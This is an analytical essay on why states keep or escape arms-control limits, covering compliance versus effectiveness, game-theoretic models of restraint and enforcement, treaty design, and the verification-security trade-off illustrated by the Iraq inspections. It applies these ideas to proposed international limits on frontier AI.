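# Self-interest and compliance in arms control, and what they imply for limits on AI

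## What counts as keeping an arms limit

In arms control, states, usually rivals, agree to limit the weapons they build, hold, test or use. Modern examples include the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, and the conventions against gas, germ weapons and landmines. Governments now argue over whether anything similar could work for artificial intelligence. A common claim in that argument is that states keep the limits that cost them little and escape the ones that cost them much. The claim may well be true, but as usually stated it is hard to test, because "keep", "escape" and "cost" can each mean several things.

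Events in November 2026 seem to illustrate this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen, agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Four days before Bessent spoke, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. On the day of the talks, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

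This could be read as a small example of the claim, since the easy promise was accepted and the hard one refused. But neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If neither military meant to let software launch a major operation alone, both can keep the promise indefinitely without changing what they do. Whether that would count as successful arms control depends on the definitions.

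### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

The most widely used definition of arms control comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) presents this definition alongside half-forgotten alternatives, including Robert Bowie's, which covers any agreement among several powers to regulate their military "capability or potential". The word "potential" matters for AI because a large data centre, unlike a warhead, is military potential.

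A constraint is a rule that forbids or caps something a state could otherwise build, hold, test or use. Compliance is conduct that matches the rule, whatever the reason for it, so the rule must be definite enough to compare conduct against. China's Foreign Ministry complained that the new American chip controls violated understandings between the two countries, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Without an agreed public text, outsiders cannot check whether they did.

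The phrase "whatever the reason" also does a lot of work. In the 1990s the states of the former Soviet Union complied perfectly with many environmental treaties, because their economies had collapsed and pollution had fallen with output. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, uses the case to separate compliance from effectiveness, which is the difference a treaty makes to conduct, compared with what the state would have done without it. Here compliance was perfect and effectiveness was zero. He sees something similar in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Many of them had none and were not developing any, so their good record is weak evidence that the treaty held them back. (It may still have held back others.)

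The third term, depth, is how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure it by what the treaty requires, so depth describes the treaty's terms, unlike effectiveness, which describes the conduct that follows. The three can differ widely. Suppose, as an invented example, that a state would have built 140 missiles without a treaty, and that the treaty accounts for any difference between that number and what the state builds.

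| Treaty limit | Missiles the state builds | Does it comply? | Depth | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 140 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 120 | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 115 | No | 40 | 25 |

The state in the bottom row violated the limit, yet it gave up the most missiles. Raustiala gives a real example of this pattern in Los Angeles, which has never met American clean-air standards for long. In the late 1980s the city could exceed the ozone limit on 180 days of the year, but the official estimate for 1999 was under sixty. Counting only compliance would miss this improvement and record failure throughout.

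High compliance is also misleading because states choose the treaties they sign. Downs and colleagues compare this to local orchestras that switch to easier music after their rehearsals are cut. A school board member who doesn't know about the switch counts very few mistakes at their concerts and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. Governments likewise avoid agreements they expect to break, so a low rate of violation may show only that they picked easy ones. The distortion that arises when states join mainly those treaties they already meant to keep is called the selection effect.

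A treaty's depth is how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, which can only be estimated. Downs and colleagues suggest two baselines, both of which they admit are crude: the situation at signing, or a projection of the trend up to that date. The result also depends on what one counts. SALT II, the US-Soviet agreement of 1979, looks deep if one counts missile launchers and bombers, which it called for cutting significantly, but not if one counts total nuclear weapons, which it allowed to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder still to judge. They look deep against either baseline, but both baselines describe the behaviour of a Soviet state that was about to disappear.

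### Ways out of a limit

A state that dislikes a constraint has five ways to escape it, and two of them come before there is anything to keep.

A state can refuse to join an arms limit. It can also wait to sign until its conduct already fits the rule, a pattern Raustiala notes among governments accepting obligations under the International Monetary Fund. Or it can negotiate a limit too weak to constrain it. Raustiala reports that for most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch.

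Defection covers secret violation, open violation and lawful withdrawal by a state that has already joined an agreement. Japan violated a limit in secret between the world wars. One of its cruisers, the *Atago*, exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, according to figures that Downs and colleagues cite. The United States openly violated the postwar trade rules with its sugar quotas and took the consequences. Many arms treaties let a member leave after giving notice, as the United States did in 2002 when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 limit on missile defences.

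Anyone who counts only violations will therefore miss most of the states that avoid a limit. Suppose ten states consider a ban on a weapon. Four refuse to join. Of the six that join, one withdraws two years later, one cheats and is never caught, and four keep the ban. The official record shows no violations, yet only four of the ten states have kept the limit. If two of those four never wanted the weapon, the ban has restrained only two states.

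The legal scholar Louis Henkin observed that almost all nations keep almost all of their international obligations almost all of the time. Raustiala replies that this could be true even of a body of law that had no effect.

### The price of restraint

The price of restraint is what a state gives up, at a given time, by keeping a constraint. It has four parts.

The most obvious is military advantage, which includes the use of the forbidden weapon and the danger of being caught without it if a rival cheats. Donald Brennan, another early theorist Krepon quotes, included that danger in his definition of arms control, which he said should reduce the hazards of existing policies by more than the risk that the controls themselves introduce.

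A second part is economic value, which matters most for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. Nerve gas shells have little commercial value, but frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, is commercially useful because the same model that might plan a cyberattack also writes commercial software.

The third is the loss of secrecy, because a state may have to show inspectors things it would rather hide, including things the limit does not cover, to prove that it is keeping the limit. The last is the cost of adjustment, which includes scrapping equipment, closing production lines, and finding other work for the people who ran them.

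The same terms can burden one signatory much more than another. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay on why governments negotiate arms agreements, lists advantage as a purpose alongside disarmament and stability. A government that seeks advantage looks for terms that bind its rival more tightly than itself. Between the wars the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of theirs. Equal terms can also give a government an advantage if they restrict a technology in which its rival is ahead.

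How much a state gives up by keeping an arms limit also changes over time. A new invention can make a forbidden weapon far more useful than it was at signing, and a rival's build-up can make the need for it more urgent. Raustiala expected the post-Soviet states to start breaking their environmental commitments as their economies recovered, even though the treaties themselves would not have changed.

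A constraint is light here if a state gives up little compared with what it gains from the agreement, and burdensome if it gives up a lot by the same comparison. A state might give up a great deal and still benefit if its rival gives up more.

### A version of the claim that could be wrong

If the claim is right and two constraints offer a state about the same gain, the state will more often refuse, dilute, break or leave the more burdensome one. Defection should also become more likely if a constraint grows more burdensome after signature and the gain does not increase.

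The claim that states are less likely to keep limits that burden them more would be weakened if states had kept burdensome limits for a long time, provided that they had the means to break them and the burden stayed high throughout. It would also be weakened if states had broken limits that burdened them little, or if their conduct had stayed the same when the burden rose steeply. Because the claim is about likelihood, a single such case would not refute it, but a run of them would.

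Fear of punishment should count as a rival explanation of why a state kept a burdensome limit. If a state keeps such a limit because it fears sanctions, one could call the limit a light burden because the sanctions would have been worse. But then every limit that any state keeps would be a light burden by definition. No evidence could count against the claim, which would mean only that states do what they prefer to do.

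It is a similar mistake to infer how much a limit demanded of a state from whether the state complied. Whaling quotas matched what the industry as a whole wanted, so they seemed to demand little, and compliance appeared nearly perfect. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data and may have gone well over its quotas. A defender of the self-interest explanation could reply that the quotas must have been a burden for the Soviet fleet in particular. That may be true, but if the only evidence for it is that the Soviets cheated, the argument is circular. It is also circular to conclude that a limit demanded little because it lasted.

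An analyst can avoid circular reasoning by estimating what a government gave up under a limit from evidence that predates the defection. Budgets and procurement plans from before the treaty show what the government meant to build. Internal military assessments show what its officers thought they were losing, and the negotiating record shows which clauses the delegation fought hardest to remove. For dual-use technology, sales and investment figures also help. All of this evidence is imperfect, but private documents deserve more weight than public statements because negotiators exaggerate their sacrifices to win concessions and officers sometimes overstate the damage from cuts. The gain from the agreement must also be estimated from evidence that predates the defection, or the reasoning becomes circular again.

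The claim has three serious alternatives. On the enforcement view, states keep even burdensome limits when they expect the punishment for cheating to outweigh the gain. On the management view, most governments intend to comply, and breaches come mainly from ambiguous texts, limited capacity, and social or economic upheavals beyond their control. On explanations based on norms or domestic law, officials keep a limit because they have come to regard the prohibited conduct as wrong, or because their own institutions hold them to it.

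A limit that requires little sacrifice and that every state keeps fits all of these explanations of compliance, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Unusual cases are more informative. If a willing but disorganised government broke a limit that required little sacrifice, that favours the management explanation. If a limit that required a large sacrifice held under a credible threat, that favours enforcement, and if it held with no apparent threat, that points towards norms or domestic law.

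### What different kinds of evidence can show

Game theory can show when keeping a limit would be in a government's interest under a given set of payoffs, but not whether real governments face those payoffs or see them accurately.

Statistical studies are good at finding patterns because they cover many states. Their major weakness is the selection effect, since states that join a treaty differ from those that stay out in ways that also affect their conduct. Downs and colleagues argue that we can learn more about states' motives from violations than from treaties. States may sign few agreements that tempt them to cheat, but those few should account for a disproportionate share of violations.

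Treaty histories are the best source on how much a limit burdens a state, because archives can show how heavy officials thought the burden was before they decided to keep or break the limit. But there are few major arms treaties, and more documents survive from some parties than from others. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that historians have few documents from the Soviet side. Any judgement about a treaty's effectiveness also rests on a guess about what would have happened without it.

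Survey experiments avoid that guess. A researcher can describe the same agreement to two randomly assigned groups, change only how burdensome it is, and compare the answers. No government will ever arrange such a test with a real treaty. But respondents give up nothing when they say they would support a burdensome limit, and they are rarely the people who decide.

What governments do about AI is the most relevant evidence but also the most limited, because most of their commitments are recent and vague. The Shenzhen understanding is not yet evidence for or against the claim, because neither government has published what the understanding requires, and nobody outside them knows whether either had planned to do anything else.

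## When rivals have reason to keep a limit: the game-theory account

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its standard model of an arms limit is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two rivals does better by arming, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither armed than if both did.

The game has four possible payoffs for each state. A state gets T if it arms alone, C if both hold back, R if both arm, and S if it holds back alone. (R here stands for the arms race, though many textbooks give the letter another meaning.) T is the highest payoff, followed by C, R, and S. A state therefore does better by arming whether its rival holds back (T instead of C) or arms (R instead of S). So both arm and get R, when they could both have had C.

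Rivals who meet every year may have reason to keep a limit, because a state that cheats can lose the deal later. They have no such reason if they meet only once. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Each side may leave the other's satellites alone for fear of losing its own.

### When restraint pays

Suppose both sides keep a limit until one of them detects cheating, and then both arm permanently. Game theorists call this a grim strategy. A side that cheats receives T until its rival finds out, k periods later, and R from then on. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of benefit next period. A δ of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent. δ is lower for a government that is impatient or doubts the treaty will still matter next year.

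The first k periods then make up a share 1 − δ^k of the value of the whole future, and everything after them makes up the remaining δ^k. Keeping the limit is at least as good as cheating when

C ≥ (1 − δ^k)T + δ^k R

which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The top of the fraction, T − C, is what a rival gives up in each period by keeping the limit. The bottom adds C − R, the gain from having the agreement instead of an arms race. The fraction therefore depends on how large the sacrifice is relative to the gain, which also determines whether a limit is light or burdensome.

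Here are two invented treaties, one shallow and one deep.

| Treaty | T | C | R | S | Price (T − C) | Gain (C − R) | Lowest δ if k = 1 | Lowest δ if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Deep | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The deep treaty is worth three times as much to both sides, but it is harder to keep because each side gives up six times as much by complying. Greater depth makes a treaty harder to keep only when the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. If the benefit had also grown sixfold, the deep treaty would have been exactly as easy to keep as the shallow one.

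The speed of detection matters at least as much. Take a government that applies a 5 percent interest rate and also sees a one in five chance each year that war, revolution or some new technology will make the treaty irrelevant. Its δ is about 0.76. It would keep the shallow treaty even if cheating took four years to detect, but it would keep the deep one only if detection took two years or less. (Faster detection usually means more inspection, which has a security cost of its own.)

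S does not appear in the condition because the cheat never receives it. The victim receives it for k periods, so S affects whether a cautious state signs. The condition must also hold for each state's own payoffs, and even then restraint is possible but not guaranteed. If each side expects the other to arm, both will arm from the start, and neither can do better by holding back alone.

### Does compliance need enforcement?

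On this account, a deep treaty needs a credible threat behind it. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, defend the management view and doubt that governments usually calculate whether to comply. They acknowledge that a general willingness to comply is an assumption. They argue that nobody could devise a count that would prove it, because nobody knows how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think the opposite view, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is just as unprovable.

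Their reasons for preferring the first assumption are largely about how bureaucracies work. Officials don't have time to reassess every treaty every year, so they follow the rule unless something has plainly changed, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. Breaking a promise also does a state more damage than the same act would if it had made no promise. Without the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a Soviet missile defence would have drawn a limited American response, but building the same system in breach of the treaty would have damaged US-Soviet relations generally.

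Chayes and Chayes blame lapses on unclear wording, limited capacity, and the time that large social and economic changes take. The wording of the ABM Treaty, for example, required early-warning radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory, and it is arguable whether Soviet radars 400 kilometres from the border did. American and West German export controls failed to stop firms in both countries from supplying Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, though both governments presumably wanted the controls to work. Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it restricts. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't gather the data without help.

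The radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia was harder to excuse. It stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and many observers saw it as a deliberate breach. But Washington never seriously pursued withdrawal, and after years of argument the Soviets admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes take this to show that a treaty can survive a serious violation. But they also report that Washington tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar, which is a form of enforcement. Their evidence on nuclear proliferation has the same problem, since American pressure ended South Korean and Taiwanese programmes to build reprocessing plants in the 1970s.

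Downs and colleagues replied that states can manage without enforcement only because they mostly sign shallow treaties. In their illustrative model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each values a payoff in the next period at 95 percent of the same payoff now. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side can punish a breach for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

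They then looked for deep treaties that had lasted without enforcement, and found few. The SALT interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels but let both sides add missiles on submarines. The Montreal Protocol, according to economists they cite, mostly wrote down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Trade rules did become deeper, and enforcement grew with them. Under the old trade regime, a country accused of a violation could veto the verdict, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization made retaliation automatic unless the offender withdraws the offending measure or provides compensation, or every member objects to the retaliation.

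Both camps cite oil pollution at sea as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The management school attributes the improvement to the new rule being easier to monitor. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a tanker without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right. In the model's terms, k fell and the punishment grew at the same time.

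The game-theory account's best evidence of plain self-interest comes from the naval treaties between the wars. Japan violated them, and so did the United States, which built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000. Vague wording explains some of the breaches, but not the ships that exceeded a stated tonnage, and both navies could have built smaller ones.

But Downs and colleagues admit that they have no easy answer to the treaties at the end of the Cold War, which cut forces deeply, including a 40 percent cut in strategic warheads under START, and contained no enforcement provisions. They also accept that new technology, changing prices, domestic transitions and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. However, states may still expect punishment when a treaty has no enforcement clause. Xinyuan Dai reads the work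 of Downs and colleagues as showing that this expectation helped some US-Soviet agreements to hold.

Each position is only partly right. Chayes and Chayes explain convincingly why governments that mean to comply sometimes fail, and help and clarification may well be enough for light limits and for rules that private firms have to carry out. But they have not shown that a burdensome limit would last without a threat, and they cannot show it by relying on an assumption that nobody can test. One study they cite supports their critics. Robert Keohane went through two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of compliance. If commitments are so rarely inconvenient, a good record of keeping them is weak evidence that governments would keep burdensome ones.

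Downs and colleagues have shown that deeper treaties need more enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma. That does not show how often governments face one, and they say their argument "fizzles" if such cases are rare. The history of trade can also be read another way, since governments keen on open markets may have wanted both deeper cuts in trade barriers and tougher courts.

### Agreeing on the terms

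Fearon argues that in nearly every international negotiation, states first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, then face the problem of enforcing it. He objects that earlier theorists treated choosing terms and preventing cheating as separate kinds of problem. Those theorists argued that a long "shadow of the future", meaning a high δ, makes cooperation more likely, but Fearon shows that it can also make states bargain harder.

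To see why, suppose the deep treaty comes in two versions, each of which gives one side 5 a year and the other 3, while an arms race still gives both 1. A state facing the worse version can sign now, or hold out for a year and sign then if the rival has not given in. By holding out, it loses 2 this year and, if the rival gives in, gains an extra 2 every year afterwards. When δ is 0.7, this is worth trying only if the chance of success is above 43 percent. When δ is 0.95, the chance only has to be above about 5 percent. The patient states that would find the treaty easiest to keep therefore also have the most reason to delay it. Fearon suggests that this may explain the early arms competition of the Cold War better than the older theory.

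*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) describes a similar difficulty today. Advocates of arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow have to worry that looking eager will invite the other side to demand concessions elsewhere, for instance over Ukraine. Weisiger also thinks that current leaders do not much fear having no agreement, and that it took the Cuban missile crisis to frighten their predecessors. In the notation above, R looks tolerable to them, so the gain C − R looks small, and even modest sacrifices for the sake of restraint seem burdensome.

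### When power is shifting

The argument so far assumes that the payoffs stay the same from year to year. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks what happens when one side is growing stronger. His subject is war, but the reasoning carries over to arms limits. A state that is ahead for the moment will accept a peaceful deal only if it gets at least as much as it could secure by using its power now. The weaker side has to promise to deliver much of that later, but Powell argues that by then it will be strong enough to want to break the promise. The state that is ahead foresees this and uses its power while it still has the advantage.

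An invented example shows how much the speed of the shift matters. The leading state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today. War destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and the winner takes the rest, so fighting is worth 56 percent of the total to the leader. If the leader's chance of winning will drop to 30 percent next year and stay there, the rival will then concede only 24 percent. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, even a deal in which the rival hands over everything this year is worth only about 32 percent overall, so the leader does better to fight. If the leader's chance will drop only to 65 percent, the same kind of deal is worth almost 57 percent, slightly more than fighting, and the peace can hold.

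In this example, both states could do better than war and neither has misjudged the other, but the rising state has no way to bind itself. Powell finds the same mechanism in surprise attacks. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) summarise his argument, a state that does not strike first gives its opponent the advantage, which amounts to a large and sudden loss of power.

A state that leads in some weapon may likewise doubt that its rival will respect a limit after catching up. Cheating itself can also shift power. The condition for restraint assumed that the two sides return to an even race once the victim detects the cheating, but a breakout, meaning a rapid move past a limit before others can respond, may give the cheat a lasting lead. Suppose a state that breaks the deep treaty gets 3 after detection instead of 1. The δ needed to deter it rises from 0.50 to 0.75 if detection takes one period,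 and from 0.84 to 0.93 if it takes four. If the state gets 4, the same as under the treaty, or more, no amount of patience will deter it. The victim therefore has to detect a breakout early in the response window, the time it has to respond before its position is lost.

Powell also describes a separate route to war. A state that deters an attack must pay for forces every year, indefinitely, and it may decide that trying to destroy the threat would be cheaper. A limit that makes deterrence less expensive weakens that motive, which adds to the value of C.

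### How treaty design lowers the price

Negotiators can do little about a rival's patience or growth, but they can write terms that make restraint less burdensome or less risky. The most important of these terms is often the right to withdraw. For example, a government might expect to gain 1 unit a year from a limit, but see a one in five chance that circumstances will change at once and make it lose 6 units a year instead. Over ten years, ignoring discounting, it would expect a net loss of 4 units, so it would refuse to sign. If it could withdraw after one bad year, it would expect a net gain of 6.8 units.

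*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) explains that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless all the other parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. An unforeseen change of circumstances justifies withdrawal only if it radically transforms the obligations and the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent. Arms negotiators have therefore tended to write their own exit clauses. Both the ABM Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let a member leave if it cites extraordinary events that endanger its supreme interests. That standard leaves room for dispute, and the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

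A notice period keeps lawful exit from becoming another way to cheat. A secret violator gets T until its rival finds out, but a state that gives notice gets only C during the notice period. By the end of it, the rival has had time to prepare, so both move straight to R. In theory, then, a state gains by leaving only if the treaty has become worse for it than an arms race. In practice, it may spend the notice period on preparations the treaty does not forbid, and so gain by leaving even when the treaty is better than a race.

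A longer notice period for withdrawal protects the states that stay, but gives less protection to a state that has to leave in an emergency. Finke recommends four months for a limit on AI training, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long, and members would need to be free to respond if an outsider was building one. This is fairly short compared with past practice, and Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010.

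Expiry dates also cap what a government can lose. If Fearon is right, they should make bargaining easier, since nobody has to live with bad terms for long. But a fixed end date can remove the incentive to comply that comes from repeated dealings. In the last period there is no future deal to lose, so both sides arm. Knowing this, neither has a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A conference that may extend the treaty helps, because neither side can be sure which period is the last. Finke sees a practical version of this danger in AI, where developers who were sure that a limit would lapse could use its final months to prepare for a surge.

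Trade agreements often contain escape clauses, which let a government temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement. Weak penalties can have the same effect. Downs and colleagues think that politicians set the penalties for protectionism high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat in a recession. Such flexibility is riskier for weapons than for tariffs, because a country can quickly restore a tariff cut, but missiles built during a suspension still exist when it ends.

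Reciprocity makes an agreement safer to sign. The law of treaties lets a state suspend an agreement after a material breach by the other side, so a victim that discovers the breach need not keep receiving S. Downs and colleagues add that retaliation only has to make the offender lose more than it gained, which may take much more than an equal response or somewhat less. Staging the cuts also helps. START spread its reductions over seven years in three phases, so neither side had to complete its cuts before seeing whether the other had begun.

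Side payments can also keep a reluctant state in an agreement. According to Chayes and Chayes, the Montreal Protocol was the first treaty whose members committed to give poorer countries significant help with the added costs of compliance. But payments make a treaty worth less to the payer, so the payer must be more patient to stay honest. Suppose that in the model one party to the deep treaty pays the other 0.5 a year until it detects cheating, and detection takes one period. The recipient then needs a δ of only 0.46 to stay honest instead of 0.50, but the payer needs 0.55. Payments therefore work best when the richer state is also the more patient one.

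### What the models leave out

In the models above, each state is a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. Chayes and Chayes, however, list the bodies that normally helped form an American position on arms control, including the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA, and a separate arms control agency. Several of these had internal divisions. A treasury may welcome a limit that seriously harms a navy. Powell shows that rival factions that can't commit to sharing power at home may produce a war that unified governments would have avoided. A post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva (2013) suggests that international institutions can change the outcome of a domestic dispute over compliance only when the supporters of compliance are strong enough to win with outside help but not without it.

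The models also treat detection as certain and never mistaken. In the 1980s American lawyers wrote detailed rules to keep tests of space-based missile defences within the ABM Treaty, but the rules were secret and some of the design limits could not be seen from outside. A test that Washington sincerely thought lawful could have looked like cheating to Moscow. Under a grim strategy one false alarm ends the treaty, so with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, two honest states would lose their agreement after twenty years on average. A more forgiving strategy avoids this but lets a real cheat get away with more. Better information does not always help, either. Powell notes that in 1939 Britain grew more certain that it faced an adversary it would rather fight than satisfy.

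Punishment is harder to organise when a treaty has more than two parties. A single small violation of a treaty with a hundred members may not be worth a response, and a state that retaliates by breaking the rules itself also hurts the members that kept them.

The most serious weakness is in the payoffs. Fearon complains that the theory gives no guidance on how to assign them, although most of the argument depends on that choice. Analysts who raise T, the payoff for cheating, only after learning that a state has cheated are again reasoning in a circle.

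## Why checking compliance can cost more than the limit

Governments often refuse inspections, including some that have nothing forbidden to hide. They refuse even though inspections could prove their honesty and fast detection makes a burdensome limit easier to keep. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is what inspectors might learn besides whether the state is complying.

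The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 percent of its output. Coe and Vaynman argue that if two rivals could foresee where an arms race would leave them, they could agree on that outcome now and save the money they would have spent on the race. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explains too little, because a state can give the other side access to see how it is arming.

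They call arms control "exceedingly rare". Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, later counted about 225 agreements since 1713, or roughly one every seventeen months, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. But nobody knows how often a worthwhile agreement was possible, so the count alone can't show that something was blocking agreements.

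### The trade-off between transparency and security

In the model, state A monitors and state B might arm. In each period, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it then decides whether to try to arm. An attempt costs c and succeeds with probability λ. A detects a failed attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B has admitted inspectors. Under a deal, A gives B a larger share as long as A detects no cheating.

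A deal can deter B from cheating in secret only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλN − c

where δ is again the discount factor. G is what the deal saves compared with the conflict or arming that would replace it, and also the most A can offer B as a reward. N is how much better off B would be if it armed successfully than if A caught and punished it. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

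If A's spies and satellites make τ high enough, the two can reach a deal without inspectors. Otherwise B has to let inspectors in. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learn how the base is laid out and what else it holds, which would help A in a war. A deal with inspectors therefore also requires that what A could get by attacking with the inspectors' information, plus what B could get by expelling them and arming, be no more than there is to share. Otherwise no division will satisfy both.

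The need to deter B sets a minimum level of detection, τ_min, and the need to keep B safe sets a maximum, τ_max. Coe and Vaynman's main result is that when spying alone is not enough, a deal is possible if and only if

τ_min ≤ τ_max.

Some level of inspection must be high enough to deter B from cheating but low enough that A would not prefer to attack.

In this invented example, the dispute is worth 10 in total and δ is 0.9. Without a deal, A attacks before B can arm. The war gives A 7 and B 2, and destroys the remaining 1. Trying to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.2 and has a one in five chance of success, which would raise B's prospects to 6. A's spies alone would detect a failed attempt 20 percent of the time. Inspectors raise that figure, but what they learn shifts some of the value of a war from B to A.

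| War value shifted to A per 10 extra points of detection | Minimum detection that deters B | Maximum detection that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.05 | 51% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 56% | 62% | Barely |
| 0.2 | 74% | 41% | No |

The weapon is equally useful to B in every row, and only the damage from inspection changes. (The minimum rises because A concedes less to B as its own prospects in a war improve.)

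The top row shows that if inspection reveals only whether B is arming, a deal is always possible, however much B is tempted to cheat. With perfect monitoring, cheating only leads to what would have happened without a deal, so A risks nothing by signing. This assumes that B can achieve little before A notices, which would be false if B could finish a weapon between two inspections.

Coe and Vaynman add in their appendix that, without a deal, B would keep inspectors out even if everyone knew it was arming, because openness would only help A fight it. So secrecy doesn't prove that a state has a hidden weapons programme. When both states can arm, a trade-off too severe for either one is enough to prevent a deal.

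### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Arms Control Association explains that the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and tied the lifting of sanctions to disarmament. Inspectors from a UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the International Atomic Energy Agency were to check Iraq's declarations. Saddam Hussein seems to have expected them to visit a few times and then certify Iraq's compliance, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010).

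The inspectors needed far more than that. American intelligence had missed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war, and Iraq hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Outsiders learned what it was still hiding only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. To be confident that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors had to see the presidential palaces, which were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work, and question the Special Security Office, the agency that hid the weapons programmes.

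But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. The United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

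By 1996 Iraq had no forbidden weapons and had suspended its programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It was therefore complying with the ban on weapons but obstructing efforts to verify this, as it was obliged to let others do. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it had weapons. US intelligence concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing them, but based this almost entirely on presumption. Analysts were not surprised to find no direct evidence, because Iraq had hidden things so well in the past.

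Saddam misjudged the Americans too. According to The Foreign Service Journal, he believed they must already know the state of his programmes, and he had learned that delaying inspectors brought only continued sanctions and very limited strikes. When Iraq offered to readmit inspectors in September 2002, it insisted that they respect its dignity and sovereignty. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* warned that accepting Iraq's terms would leave inspections too weak to work. The United States invaded the following year.

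*Beware of Dog*, an essay that draws on the FBI's interrogations of Saddam, instead explains his behaviour as a bluff to discourage Iran and other enemies. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation, citing Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it and plenty against it.

The possibility that Washington would have rejected any terms is harder to dismiss. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) argued that inspections had kept Iraq's capacity for aggression acceptably low, and blamed the crisis on the American policy of regime change. Iraq also doubted that cooperating would be rewarded. According to the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons programmes after the invasion, Iraq refused long-term monitoring until November 1993 because it equated the presence of inspectors with continued sanctions.

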